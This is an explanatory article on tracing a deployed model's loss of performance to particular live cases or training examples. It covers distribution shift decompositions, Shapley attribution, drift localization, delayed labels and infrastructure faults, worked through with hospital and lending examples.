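# Which data points drive a deployed model's loss of performance: per-instance influence analysis

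## What does it mean for a data point to drive a model's degradation?

A machine-learning model is a program that computes a prediction from an input, using numerical parameters fitted to past data. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will deteriorate, and lenders use them to score loan applicants. Large language models, which produce text, are also machine-learning models. A model that did well in testing often does worse in use. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, 81% of which were less accurate on data from outside sources. Per-instance influence analysis is the attempt to trace such a loss of performance to particular data points. These may be the patients, applications or prompts on which the model now fails, or the training records that caused the failures.

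### Loss, windows and shifts

Loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. In its simplest form, it is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average over many cases is the error rate. Other kinds of loss also depend on how confident the model was in the wrong answer. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct text.

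A fall in performance is a comparison of two periods. The reference window is the earlier period that sets the expected performance, and the live window is the period of use in which operators see the drop. Degradation is a rise in average loss, or a fall in accuracy, between them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, write the condition as

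E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] > E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

Here f is the model, X the input, Y the true outcome and ℓ the loss. Performance has degraded when the average loss over the new population Q exceeds the average over the original population P. The same definition applies whether P and Q come from different periods or different places. For example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job was right for 70% of people there and 61% of people in Maryland.

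Nobody altered that model between the two states. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* contrasts a locked model with a continually learning one, which has a defined process for changing its own behaviour. A locked (or frozen) model's parameters and training data stay the same for as long as it is in service. Its average loss can still rise, because the loss is averaged over the cases that arrive, and those cases change.

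The data a deployed model receives can change in two ways. Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, a model that was always weak on patients over 80 may start to receive more of them. According to *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, even a well-specified model can degrade this way if the population moves into a region that the training data barely cover. Outcome shift, which much of the literature calls concept shift or concept drift, is a change in the outcome for a given input. For instance, a new treatment may save patients whom the model still rates as likely to die.

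Covariate shift and outcome shift often occur together. Hospitals began using new diagnosis codes during the coronavirus pandemic, and *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* reports that models trained on the earlier codes did worse from 2020 onwards because both the frequency of the codes and the relations among them had changed. Covariate shift can be detected from the inputs alone, but detecting outcome shift requires the true outcomes of the new cases, a limitation that *Explanation Shift* (2023) acknowledges in its own monitoring method.

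### Three questions and their counterfactuals

The question of which data drove a drop in performance can mean three things. An operator may want to know which live inputs account for the extra loss. A developer is more likely to ask which training examples led the model to learn the error. If a new version replaced the old one between the two windows being compared, both may ask which data added in that update made the new version worse.

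Each question involves a counterfactual, a situation that did not occur but could have. In *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, Höfler (2005) gives the example of a patient who recovers after a treatment. The treatment caused the recovery if the same patient, at the same time, would have stayed ill under the alternative. The effect being estimated depends on the alternative, so a trial of a drug against a placebo estimates a different effect from a trial against an established drug.

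For live cases, the model stays fixed, and the analyst asks what its average loss would have been if cases like those in the reference window had arrived in place of some group. For training examples, the live cases stay fixed and the training data vary. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) takes the natural ideal for attributing a loss to be the difference in loss on a given case if some part of the training data had not been available. For an update, the starting model and the live cases stay fixed, and the alternative is an update without some of the added data, or no update at all. If the model is frozen, there are no updates to analyze, but the question about training examples still applies, even though none of them has changed.

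### One hospital, three answers

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will deteriorate. The model made 100 errors in 1,000 cases in the reference window and 160 in 1,000 in the live window. The error rate has risen by six percentage points, about four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Since the reference window, a new clinic has begun referring patients, and 300 of the live cases come from it.

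| Live cases | Number | Errors | Error rate | Errors expected at the reference rate (10%) | Excess errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New clinic | 300 | 90 | 30% | 30 | 60 |
| All others | 700 | 70 | 10% | 70 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 16% | 100 | 60 |

A group's contribution to the drop is its share of the live cases multiplied by the difference between its error rate and the reference rate. For the clinic this is 0.3 × (30% − 10%), or six percentage points. For all other cases it is 0.7 × (10% − 10%), or zero, so the clinic accounts for the whole drop.

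About 30 of the clinic's 90 errors are not part of the drop, because the model would have made about that many on 300 patients of the earlier kind. If those patients had come instead, the live window would have ended with 100 errors, as before.

An operator who opens the 90 files will want to set aside the 30 expected errors, but the counts don't show which ones they are. In the comparison just made, those 30 errors concern other patients, who never came, so no particular files correspond to them. The operator could instead compare the same 300 patients under the hospital's old conditions, for example with their blood tests done in its own laboratory. Suppose the model would then have been wrong on 30 of them. The totals would be the same whether all 30 are among the 90, so that the clinic's conditions produced 60 new errors, or none are, so that the conditions produced 90 new errors and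 removed 30 old ones. Höfler gives the general reason, which is that each individual can be observed under only one condition, so we can usually estimate average effects but not the cause of a single outcome. He also warns against the common fallacy of taking the excess share among the exposed (here 60 out of 90) for the probability that the exposure caused a given case.

The counts also don't show which kind of shift occurred. Suppose that 100 of the reference patients were frail, and that the model was wrong on 30 of them and on 70 of the other 900. If the clinic refers only frail patients and the rest of the intake keeps its old mix, the expected errors match the table exactly, through covariate shift alone. But the table would look the same if the clinic instead referred an ordinary mix of patients and reported one blood test in a different unit, so that the same recorded value went with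 a different outcome.

Here the new clinic is the right place to look, but a conspicuous change is not always the one that matters. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Two of the hospitals had moved to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, but this caused no detectable shift in the data. At another hospital, a change in the number of tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, did cause a detectable shift. Along with this shift, the model's AUROC for patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26. (AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) When no label such as "new clinic" is available, drift localization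 methods search for the individual cases that belong to the changed part of the data.

The same 90 errors can also be traced to training examples. For instance, the hospital's training archive might hold 200 records of frail patients who went to a hospice but whom a clerk entered as recovered. A model fitted to these records will underestimate the risk of frail patients. This added little to the loss in the reference window, when frail patients were few, but it adds much more once the clinic refers them in large numbers. The 200 records are harmful examples for the live window, meaning that removing them from the training set would lower the live loss, even though nobody has changed them since training.

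To confirm it, the hospital would remove the records, retrain, and run the new model on the same 300 patients. If the errors fell from 90 to 50, the records would account for a net 40 of them. The hospital could also see on which patients the two models differ, because a model, unlike a patient, can be observed under both conditions. But training usually involves chance, so two runs on identical data can differ on individual patients. The comparison is also between whole models. *GUDA* (2026), a method that attributes generated images to groups of training images, uses "counterfactual" in this operational sense and makes no causal claim about single units. Retraining without each record in turn usually takes too much compute, and influence functions are one way to estimate the result without retraining.

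There may also be no record at fault. If the archive contained hardly any frail patients, the model fails because it had too few examples of them, and removing existing examples will not help.

Suppose, lastly, that before the live window the hospital had updated the model by training it further on 5,000 recent records. The staff can run the old version on the 1,000 live cases. If it also makes 160 errors, the update did not raise the error rate. If it makes 100, the update accounts for the entire drop in performance, and the clinic is only where the extra errors appear. The table is correct in either case, but an operator who stopped there might renegotiate the contract with the clinic when the remedy was to reinstall the old version. Finding out which of the 5,000 records caused the harm would require rerunning the update several times, leaving out some of the records each time.

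### The choice of target quantity

The hospital also has to decide which number it wants explained: the 90 errors at the clinic, all 160 live errors, or the gap of 60 between the windows. Analysts call this number the target quantity, and a different choice can produce a different list of culprits. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, make the dependence explicit. They define the influence of training example k on a case q as the expected value of

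B(q; θ_k) − B(q; θ),

where B is the measured behaviour, θ the actual model, and θ_k the model that results from some intervention on example k. The definition has no fixed content until one has chosen the behaviour, the intervention (removing the example, for instance, or giving it more weight) and the training process that leads to θ_k.

One experiment used a classifier of clothing images simple enough for the influences to be computed exactly. The ranking of training examples changed markedly when influence was measured on the model's raw score for a class instead of the loss, and changed again when examples were given more weight instead of being removed. Two methods can therefore disagree about which examples matter even when both are accurate.

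In a test with more practical bearing, they fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions after giving some training examples wrong answers and others mismatched explanations. Attribution scores based on the answer detected the examples with wrong answers with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.64 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Scores based on the loss over the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13 for the same examples, but did better at detecting mismatched explanations. An operator who defaults to average loss over the whole response may therefore miss the examples that caused the particular failure users complain about.

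### How feature attribution differs

Most explanations of single predictions use feature attribution, which scores the parts of one input, such as pixels, words or laboratory values, by their effect on the model's output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses it alongside data attribution, which scores training examples by their effect on the model during training. A simple form of feature attribution covers part of an image with a grey square and records how the prediction changes, while the model's parameters stay fixed.

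For one of the clinic's 90 files, feature attribution might show that a normal heart rate lowered the predicted risk. This may help a doctor judge the prediction, but it does not show whether the model made the same mistake on similar patients before the clinic opened, or which records led it to give heart rate so much weight. Feature attribution explains an output, so it can be computed whether the prediction is right or wrong.

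The two kinds of attribution overlap. Zhang and colleagues point out that both rely on the same techniques, chiefly perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. Feature attribution can also help explain a drop in performance. The method in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) searches for a minimal set of features for updating the old model so that it recovers the performance it lost in the new population. If the clinic's problem were a blood test recorded in the wrong unit, this search might well identify the test sooner than anyone could read 90 files. The hospital would still have to find out which patients the faulty values had affected.

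## Did the data cause the drop, and what changed?

Attribution methods return a ranked list of data points for any drop in performance, including one that the data did not cause. An operator should therefore first check that the drop is larger than chance would produce and that the software around the model is working. If the data did change, the operator should then work out how much of the drop came from new inputs and how much from new outcomes.

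### Sampling noise

Even if nothing has changed, two windows will rarely show exactly the same error rate. A statistics textbook from MacEwan University gives the usual confidence interval for the difference between two proportions. For error rates e₀ and e₁ on n₀ reference cases and n₁ live cases, the 95% interval is

(e₁ − e₀) ± 1.96 × √[e₀(1 − e₀)/n₀ + e₁(1 − e₁)/n₁].

The interval for the hospital's rise in error rate from 10% to 16%, with 1,000 cases in each window, runs from 3.1 to 8.9 percentage points. If each window had only 100 cases and the error rates were the same, the interval would run from −3.3 to 15.3 points, so the staff could not rule out that the model was as good as before.

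The formula requires at least five errors and five correct predictions in each window. According to the CBU statistics Wiki, which a Cambridge research unit maintains, Newcombe (1998) compared eleven methods and found this interval biased when the difference is close to zero. He recommended one based on Wilson's interval for a single proportion. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals of this type for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

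The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, so the interval is too narrow if the same patients return several times. Repeated checking also produces false alarms. A team that computes a 95% interval every week should expect about one a year (52 × 2.5% = 1.3), even if the model's performance never changes.

Comparing two model versions on the same cases can give a narrower interval, because the analyst can work with the difference on each case. Suppose an old version makes 100 errors on 1,000 cases and a new version makes 160. If only the new version gets 80 of those cases wrong and only the old version gets 20 wrong, the interval for the rise in error rate is 4.1 to 7.9 percentage points.

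### Faults outside the data

A real drop may still have nothing to do with the data. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made answers from the company's language model, Claude, worse in August and early September of that year. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to one version, Sonnet 4, started going to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The second bug, a misconfiguration, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The third, in a compiler, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

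An analyst can test whether the data is at fault by resending the failing inputs to a copy of the model on a setup known to work. If the answers recover, the fault lies in how the company runs the model. The compiler bug would have required more than one repeat, because the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. An analyst who instead looked for a topic the failing prompts shared, or for training examples that resembled them, would probably have found some, but they would not have been the cause of the bad answers.

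Anthropic had trouble detecting the problem. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the failing conversations. The problem affected users unevenly, since a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. A sample of bad cases would therefore have contained clusters from particular users, which an analyst could easily mistake for a weakness on those users' kind of work.

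Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool in the spring of 2026 to three product changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers. Engineers found the harm from the instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and rerunning a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

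Faults can also occur in the pipeline that records the inputs. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, and more of them will then leave. It may also fall because the software fails to match some users to their listening history and enters zero, even though their behaviour has not changed. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases, but a change in behaviour calls for retraining or recalibration, while a failed match calls for a repair to the pipeline. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats adapting a model to corrupted data as an error, because the relation the model should learn has not changed.

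### The two-part decomposition

If the software and the pipeline are sound, the analyst can divide the drop between covariate shift and outcome shift. Let Z₀(x) be the model's expected loss on input x in the reference window, and Z₁(x) its expected loss on the same input in the live window. E₀ and E₁ stand for averages over the inputs that arrived in each window. The drop is E₁[Z₁] − E₀[Z₀]. Adding and subtracting E₁[Z₀], the loss the model would have had on the live inputs if outcomes had followed the old pattern, gives

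E₁[Z₁] − E₀[Z₀] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

The part in round brackets measures covariate shift, because the mix of inputs changes while the loss at each input stays fixed. The remaining term measures outcome shift, because the loss at each input changes while the live inputs stay fixed.

For example, suppose a lender's model does worse because more self-employed people apply and because the model has also become less accurate on them.

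| Applicants | Share, reference | Share, live | Error rate, reference | Error rate, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 20% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Salaried | 80% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 8% | 15% |

With the live mix of applicants but the old error rates, the model would have been wrong on 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11% of applicants. Covariate shift therefore accounts for 11 − 8 = 3 percentage points of the drop, and outcome shift accounts for the other 15 − 11 = 4.

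The outcome-shift term includes anything that raises the loss at an unchanged recorded input. A server bug like Anthropic's or an update to the model between the windows would count toward it, even if no outcome had changed. Attributing the term to changed outcomes is therefore justified only after checking for these other causes.

Outcome shift is hard to test for directly. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that standard two-sample tests compare whole distributions and cannot directly test the distribution of outcomes for a given input. These tests also don't measure how much a shift affects the model's performance, whereas the decomposition does. SHIFT, a method for finding the affected subgroups, builds on the distinction made in the decomposition.

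### Comparing losses on shared inputs

The calculation of E₁[Z₀] needs an old error rate for every kind of live input. If no self-employed people had applied in the reference window, there would be no such rate for them. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two windows on a shared distribution of inputs, with density proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the densities of the inputs in the reference and live windows. The result is high only where both windows have many cases. Writing E_S for an average over these shared inputs, they split the drop into three parts:

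- E_S[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀] is large if the live window contains more of the inputs that the model already found hard.
- E_S[Z₁ − Z₀] is the outcome shift, measured only on inputs common to both windows.
- E₁[Z₁] − E_S[Z₁] is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before.

For the lender, the shared distribution is 28% self-employed and 72% salaried. The three parts come to 1.2, 2.8 and 3.0 points.

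To estimate E_S[Z₀] and E_S[Z₁], the analyst trains a second classifier to predict which window an input came from. The inputs it can't classify confidently are the shared ones. If the windows are equal in size, the analyst weights each reference case by the estimated probability that it came from the live window, and each live case by the estimated probability that it came from the reference window. The weighted average losses for the reference and live cases are the two estimates.

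Cai and colleagues tried this on the employment model that did worse in Maryland than in West Virginia. They had deliberately left each person's level of education out of the model's inputs. Their method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to outcome shift, with a standard error of about 1 point. It attributed 0.8 points to an increase in hard-but-familiar inputs and 1.4 points to unfamiliar inputs, each with a standard error of about 0.7. Adding education to the inputs and retraining on West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

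The outcome shift here came from a shift in education, which was not among the model's inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so people with the same recorded traits had different chances of having a job. So whether a change counts as covariate or outcome shift depends on what the operator records.

The same dependence appears with images. Cai and colleagues compared two classifiers on the same satellite photographs and correct labels, using each model's internal features as the inputs. Both had learned from images taken before 2013 and did about seven points worse on images from 2016 onwards. Outcome shift accounted for almost none of the standard model's drop, but it accounted for 5.3 points of the drop in the other model, which had been trained to represent old and new images similarly.

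The method can estimate outcome shift only for the kinds of input that appear in both windows, so limited overlap restricts what the result means. In another census test, the researchers trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The method attributed 17.2 points to unfamiliar inputs and almost nothing to outcome shift. This was correct, because the researchers had created the shift by selecting on age. But the estimate of outcome shift covered only people aged 25 or under, because only they appeared in both datasets. If the relation between older people's traits and their employment had also changed, the method would have attributed the extra loss to unfamiliar inputs. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is invalid if the two windows share no inputs.

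### Shapley values and causal mechanisms

The lender's drop also divides differently if the analyst changes the error rates before the mix of applicants. Applying the new error rates to the old mix gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, so outcome shift accounts for 2 points and covariate shift for 5. The split differs by 2 points between the two orders because the model got worse on the same group that grew.

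Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, settle this by averaging over every order in which the players could join. If v(C) is the result that a set of players C achieves alone and n is the number of players, then player d receives

φ(d) = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with d) − v(C)],

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves d out. The shares always add up to the whole result, and a player who never changes it receives zero. (Data Shapley applies the same rule to training examples.)

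| How the lender's 7-point drop is divided | Covariate shift | Outcome shift |
|---|---|---|
| Change the applicants first | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Change the error rates first | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Shapley values | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Shared distribution | 4.2 | 2.8 |

All four rows are arithmetically correct. They measure slightly different things, so an operator who tracks the split from month to month should use the same method throughout.

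*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses Shapley values to divide a drop more finely. It starts from a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a mechanism, meaning its distribution given its direct causes, and the drop is divided among these mechanisms. The value of a set of mechanisms is the change in average loss if only those mechanisms had switched to their new form. Nobody has observed most of these partly changed populations, so the method simulates them by reweighting cases from the original population.

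In one experiment, they trained a model to predict death in intensive care on data from four hospitals in the American Midwest, then applied it to four in the South. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew age was part of the problem. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the change in age. When they added older Midwestern patients and retrained, the drop in performance shrank by 36.6%. This supports the attribution to age, but they had no known answer to check the other mechanisms' shares against.

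This approach depends on the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts Y from X. Its loss rises by the same amount whether Y causes X and the distribution of Y shifts, or X causes Y and the distribution of X shifts, but a different mechanism is responsible in each case. The analyst has to supply the direction of causation because observational data cannot in general reveal it. When the researchers gave their method the wrong graph for a synthetic example, it divided the drop between both mechanisms.

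Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) object in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that complete knowledge of the causal mechanisms is unattainable in practice. This objection is serious for a hospital record with hundreds of variables, but weaker when the analyst groups the variables into a few blocks, such as age, vital signs and laboratory tests, and the causal order of the blocks is clear. The method also assumes that every relevant variable has been recorded, which can easily fail, as the census model without education shows.

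### Changes in the course of a record

An intensive-care record is a series of measurements, and a shift in how the measurements change over time may matter more than a shift in their average. *Going Beyond Static* (Liu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) summarizes each series by properties such as its slope, short-term variability and number of abrupt changes. It scores each property by comparing the model's loss in the two populations among cases that are alike in all the other properties. The comparison combines a second model that predicts this loss with a classifier that predicts which population a case comes from, and the estimate is consistent if either is correct.

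In one test, a model learned to predict the need for mechanical ventilation from patients' first 24 hours in care. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 81.3% on data from new patients' second 24 hours. The ten highest-scoring properties all described how measurements changed over time. When the researchers ran the model on new patients' first 24 hours instead, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, so nearly all of the original drop came from the different stage of care rather than the different patients.

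This second run is stronger evidence than the scores because it changed one thing and measured the result. Each score includes any outcome shift as well as the shift in the property concerned, so the scores overlap and do not add up to the drop. The method also needs the populations to overlap, and Liu and colleagues discard cases that the classifier assigns to one population with near certainty. These cases are the least like anything in the other population, and an operator should examine them separately.

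### Late and missing outcomes

The analysis so far assumes that the analyst knows the outcome of every live case. In practice, as Leest and colleagues note, a lender may learn of a default months after the loan, and a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer complains. Some outcomes are never known, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that computing the loss on whichever outcomes have arrived introduces selection bias. For instance, if defaults become known sooner than full repayments, the early outcomes will contain too many defaults. When outcomes are only late, the operator can wait and compare only periods whose outcomes are complete. When an expert can supply the outcomes, as a doctor can by reviewing a file, the safest choice is to have the expert label a random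 sample. If the true error rate is 15%, a sample of 200 would estimate it to within about five points.

Otherwise the analyst has to estimate the loss. Importance weighting averages the known losses of the reference cases, giving more weight to cases that resemble the live ones. This estimates E₁[Z₀], the middle quantity in the two-part decomposition, and so assumes that outcome shift is zero. Optimal transport pairs each live case with reference cases and uses their outcomes for it, which assumes that the recorded inputs changed but the outcomes behind them did not.

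Leest and colleagues tested both on predicting which subscribers leave a music service. They simulated a fall in listening, a data-matching failure that set activity to zero in a random half of the records, and the two together. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
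|---|---|---|---|
| Listening behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption held. When both changes occurred, assuming that performance had not changed was more accurate than either method. The researchers' own approach uses pipeline records to reproduce the observed faults on reference cases with known outcomes, and combines this with an estimate of how the population changed. The approach generally improved the estimates in their experiments, but it depends on how much of the pipeline the operator monitors.

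Decker and colleagues cite proofs that no method can estimate a model's performance without outcomes if the data may shift in any way. Their method estimates the change in loss by optimal transport and divides it among input features with Shapley values, so its explanations depend on what the estimate assumes about outcomes.

The damage is greatest when an analyst tries to attribute the drop to single cases. If the lender had received no outcomes for the live window, importance weighting would have estimated its error rate at 11% instead of the true 15%. Of 1,000 live applicants, 400 are self-employed. The estimate would give them 80 errors instead of 120, missing the 40 that outcome shift produced. An analyst searching for the live cases or training examples behind the drop would not know that these 40 errors had occurred or which applicants they concerned.

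## Which live cases account for the drop?

Once all the outcomes are in, the lender finds that the model misjudged 150 of its 1,000 live applicants. At the reference error rate, it would have misjudged 80. As at the hospital, some of the 150 errors are not part of the drop, so the analyst has to compare each case with what was normal for similar cases.

### Excess loss

The excess loss of a live case is its observed loss minus the loss expected for such a case in the reference window. In the notation of the two-part decomposition, this is

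ℓ(f(x), y) − Z₀(x).

The model used to be wrong about 20% of self-employed applicants, so an error on one of them has an excess loss of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a correct prediction has an excess loss of −0.2. The live window contains 120 such errors and 280 correct predictions, and their excess losses sum to 120 × 0.8 − 280 × 0.2 = 40 excess errors. For salaried applicants, the sum is 30 × 0.95 − 570 × 0.05 = 0.

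These 40 errors are the four points of the drop that came from outcome shift. The three points from covariate shift are missing, because the score compares self-employed applicants only with earlier self-employed applicants, so it makes no difference how many of them apply. To include covariate shift, the analyst can subtract the overall reference loss, here 8%, from every case. The new score has two parts:

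ℓ − E₀[Z₀] = (ℓ − Z₀(x)) + (Z₀(x) − E₀[Z₀]).

The average of the first bracket over the live cases is the outcome shift, and the average of the second is the covariate shift. The second bracket is 12 points for every self-employed applicant and −3 points for every salaried one, whether or not the model was right about them. The window has 400 self-employed and 600 salaried applicants, so the second bracket adds up to 400 × 0.12 − 600 × 0.03 = 30 errors.

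A single case's excess loss is mostly noise. The error rate on self-employed applicants rose by 10 points, but each applicant's excess loss is either 0.8 or −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.46. The average over 25 such applicants has a standard error of 9 points, about as large as the rise. The standard error falls to 4.6 points for 100 applicants and 2.3 for all 400. A better estimate of Z₀ would not help much, because most of the noise comes from the outcomes.

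An analyst can reduce the noise by pooling similar cases into subgroups. Alternatively, the analyst can ignore the loss and identify which kinds of case have become more or less common.

### Drift localization

Drift localization takes the second approach. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, define the set of drifted cases as

L = {x : P(T | X = x) ≠ P(T)},

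where T is the time of observation. In other words, a case x has drifted if the distribution of its observation time, given x, differs from the overall distribution. With two windows of equal size, an input that has not drifted is equally likely to come from either.

Suppose the lender's reference window also held 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 were self-employed, compared with 400 in the live window. The live window then contains 67% of all self-employed applicants across the two windows, so this group has drifted. The salaried group has also drifted, falling from 800 to 600, which puts 43% of salaried applicants in the live window. Because shares add up to one, an increase in one group's share must reduce the share of at least one other group.

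In practice the analyst has to estimate P(T | X = x) from other cases near x. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *One or two things we know about concept drift*, compare three ways of doing so:

- The kdq-tree, one of the oldest methods, cuts the input space in half along each feature in turn for as long as enough data remain. It then compares how many cases from each window fall into each box. The cuts ignore where the data lie and when they arrived.
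- LDD-DIS is a neighbourhood method. It takes the k cases nearest to x and computes the ratio of those from one window to those from the other, minus 1. A score near zero means that the neighbourhood is evenly mixed.
- Model-based localization trains a classifier to predict which window a case came from. The score measures how far the prediction for x departs from a constant guess, on a scale from 0 to 1. With perfect predictions, the lender's self-employed applicants would score 0.08 and the salaried ones 0.01.

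All three judge whether a score is larger than chance would produce by resampling the data or shuffling the window labels.

The researchers tested the methods on points spread evenly over a square that moved slightly along its diagonal, and added features of pure noise. Points in the overlap of the old and new squares had not drifted. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a drifted point scores above an unchanged one. The kdq-tree did only slightly better than guessing, and LDD-DIS rarely reached 0.6. Model-based localization with random forests (collections of decision trees) did best. Its advantage shrank sharply when they rotated the data so the change no longer lined up with single features, because decision trees split on one feature at a time.

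These are poor results on an easy problem, and the researchers conclude that localization needs a lot of data and few features. It also needs the windows to be split at the right date. If the lender's applicants changed in March and the analyst splits the data in May, two months of new applicants count as old.

### The conformal method

If the older methods group cases without using the observation times, the groups mix drifted and unchanged cases. If they use the times to form better groups, they can't reuse the same cases to test those groups, which leaves few cases for each test. Hinder and colleagues avoid testing group by group with a method built on conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Here the possible answers are the two windows, and if the set for a case leaves one out, the case probably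 belongs to a part of the data that has changed.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, meaning a random sample with replacement, from the cases of both windows. A sample as large as the original data leaves out about 37% of the cases, which are called out-of-bag.
2. Train a classifier on the sample to predict which window a case came from.
3. For each out-of-bag case and each window, compare the classifier's score with its scores for the other out-of-bag cases that really did come from that window. The p-value is (1 + the number of those cases with an equal or lower score) / (1 + the number of those cases).
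4. Keep the smaller of the case's two p-values.
5. Repeat with new bootstrap samples, and give each case the median of its p-values.

For example, suppose the classifier gives a live patient an 8% probability of coming from the reference window. If only two of the 99 other out-of-bag patients from that window scored 8% or less, the p-value is (1 + 2) / (1 + 99) = 0.03, so the patient would have been unusual in the reference window. If the p-value for the live window is larger, the patient's result for this round is 0.03.

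The out-of-bag cases only calibrate a single number, so a fairly small set is enough and most of the data can go into training. Any classifier that gives scores will work, including neural networks, which do not sort cases into groups.

The researchers tested the method on images, with 500 runs per experiment. In two datasets, photographs of unusual objects (NINCO) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), one class appeared only before the change and another only after it. The windows before and after the change each held 60 images, and 10 of the 120 had drifted. The conformal method with a small neural network did best on both datasets. With decision trees, it beat the older tree-based test on the photographs but did comparatively badly on the clothing.

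The third dataset, photographs of ten kinds of object, had a subtler change. The only difference was that a fish, the tench, faced one way before the change and the other way after it. No method beat chance with fewer than 250 images per window, so the researchers used that many. Of the 500 images in total, 98 had drifted. Here the conformal method did best with decision trees, and its neural-network version did worse than an older method. With thousands of bootstrap samples, the tree version's median AUROC settled at about 0.9.

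An operator can't tell which classifier will best locate the drifted cases, because in real use nobody knows which cases those are. The experiments also measured only how well the methods rank cases, not how many false alarms a threshold would produce. With 60 cases per window, the ranking is more useful than the test. About 22 cases from each window are out-of-bag, so the p-value can't fall much below 1/23, or 0.04. A drifted case could pass a 5% threshold only by ranking lowest in most rounds, and no case could pass a 1% threshold, because that would take at least 99 out-of-bag cases from one window.

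### Drifted cases and costly cases

A case may have drifted without adding to the loss. A model that only has to recognize a tench may do equally well whichever way the fish faces. The lender's salaried applicants have drifted, but the model's error rate on them is still 5%. In a more extreme example from *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, Stępka and Stefanowski (2025) removed an entire cluster of one class from synthetic data and retrained the model. The new model's predictions barely differed from the old one's.

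A case can also add to the loss without having drifted. Suppose the self-employed had stayed at 20% of applicants while the model's error rate on them rose from 20% to 30%. There would be 20 more errors, but a self-employed applicant would be equally likely to come from either window, so localization on the inputs would find nothing. If the analyst included the outcome in X, self-employed people who defaulted might stand out, but only once the lender knew who had defaulted.

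A real change in outcomes can leave the loss unchanged. Suppose the default rate falls from 30% to 20% in one group and rises from 20% to 30% in another of the same size. A model that predicts repayment for everyone is wrong 25% of the time before and after, and no model using only the group could do better. Hinder and colleagues cite proofs in their survey that such changes exist for a broad range of model types, and that a change in the inputs alone can alter which model is best. According to *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022), the second effect cannot happen with decision trees or nearest-neighbour models, which can fit each region of the input space separately. A straight-line model must fit all regions with one line, so the best line depends on where most of the cases lie.

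According to the survey, model loss is a poor guide to drift. That makes sense for its main subject, monitoring factories and infrastructure, where any change in the data may mean a fault. However, an operator who has to explain a rise in loss also needs to examine the loss. Localization can show that a new kind of patient has appeared, but the operator still has to check whether the model does worse on those patients.

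### Searching for subgroups

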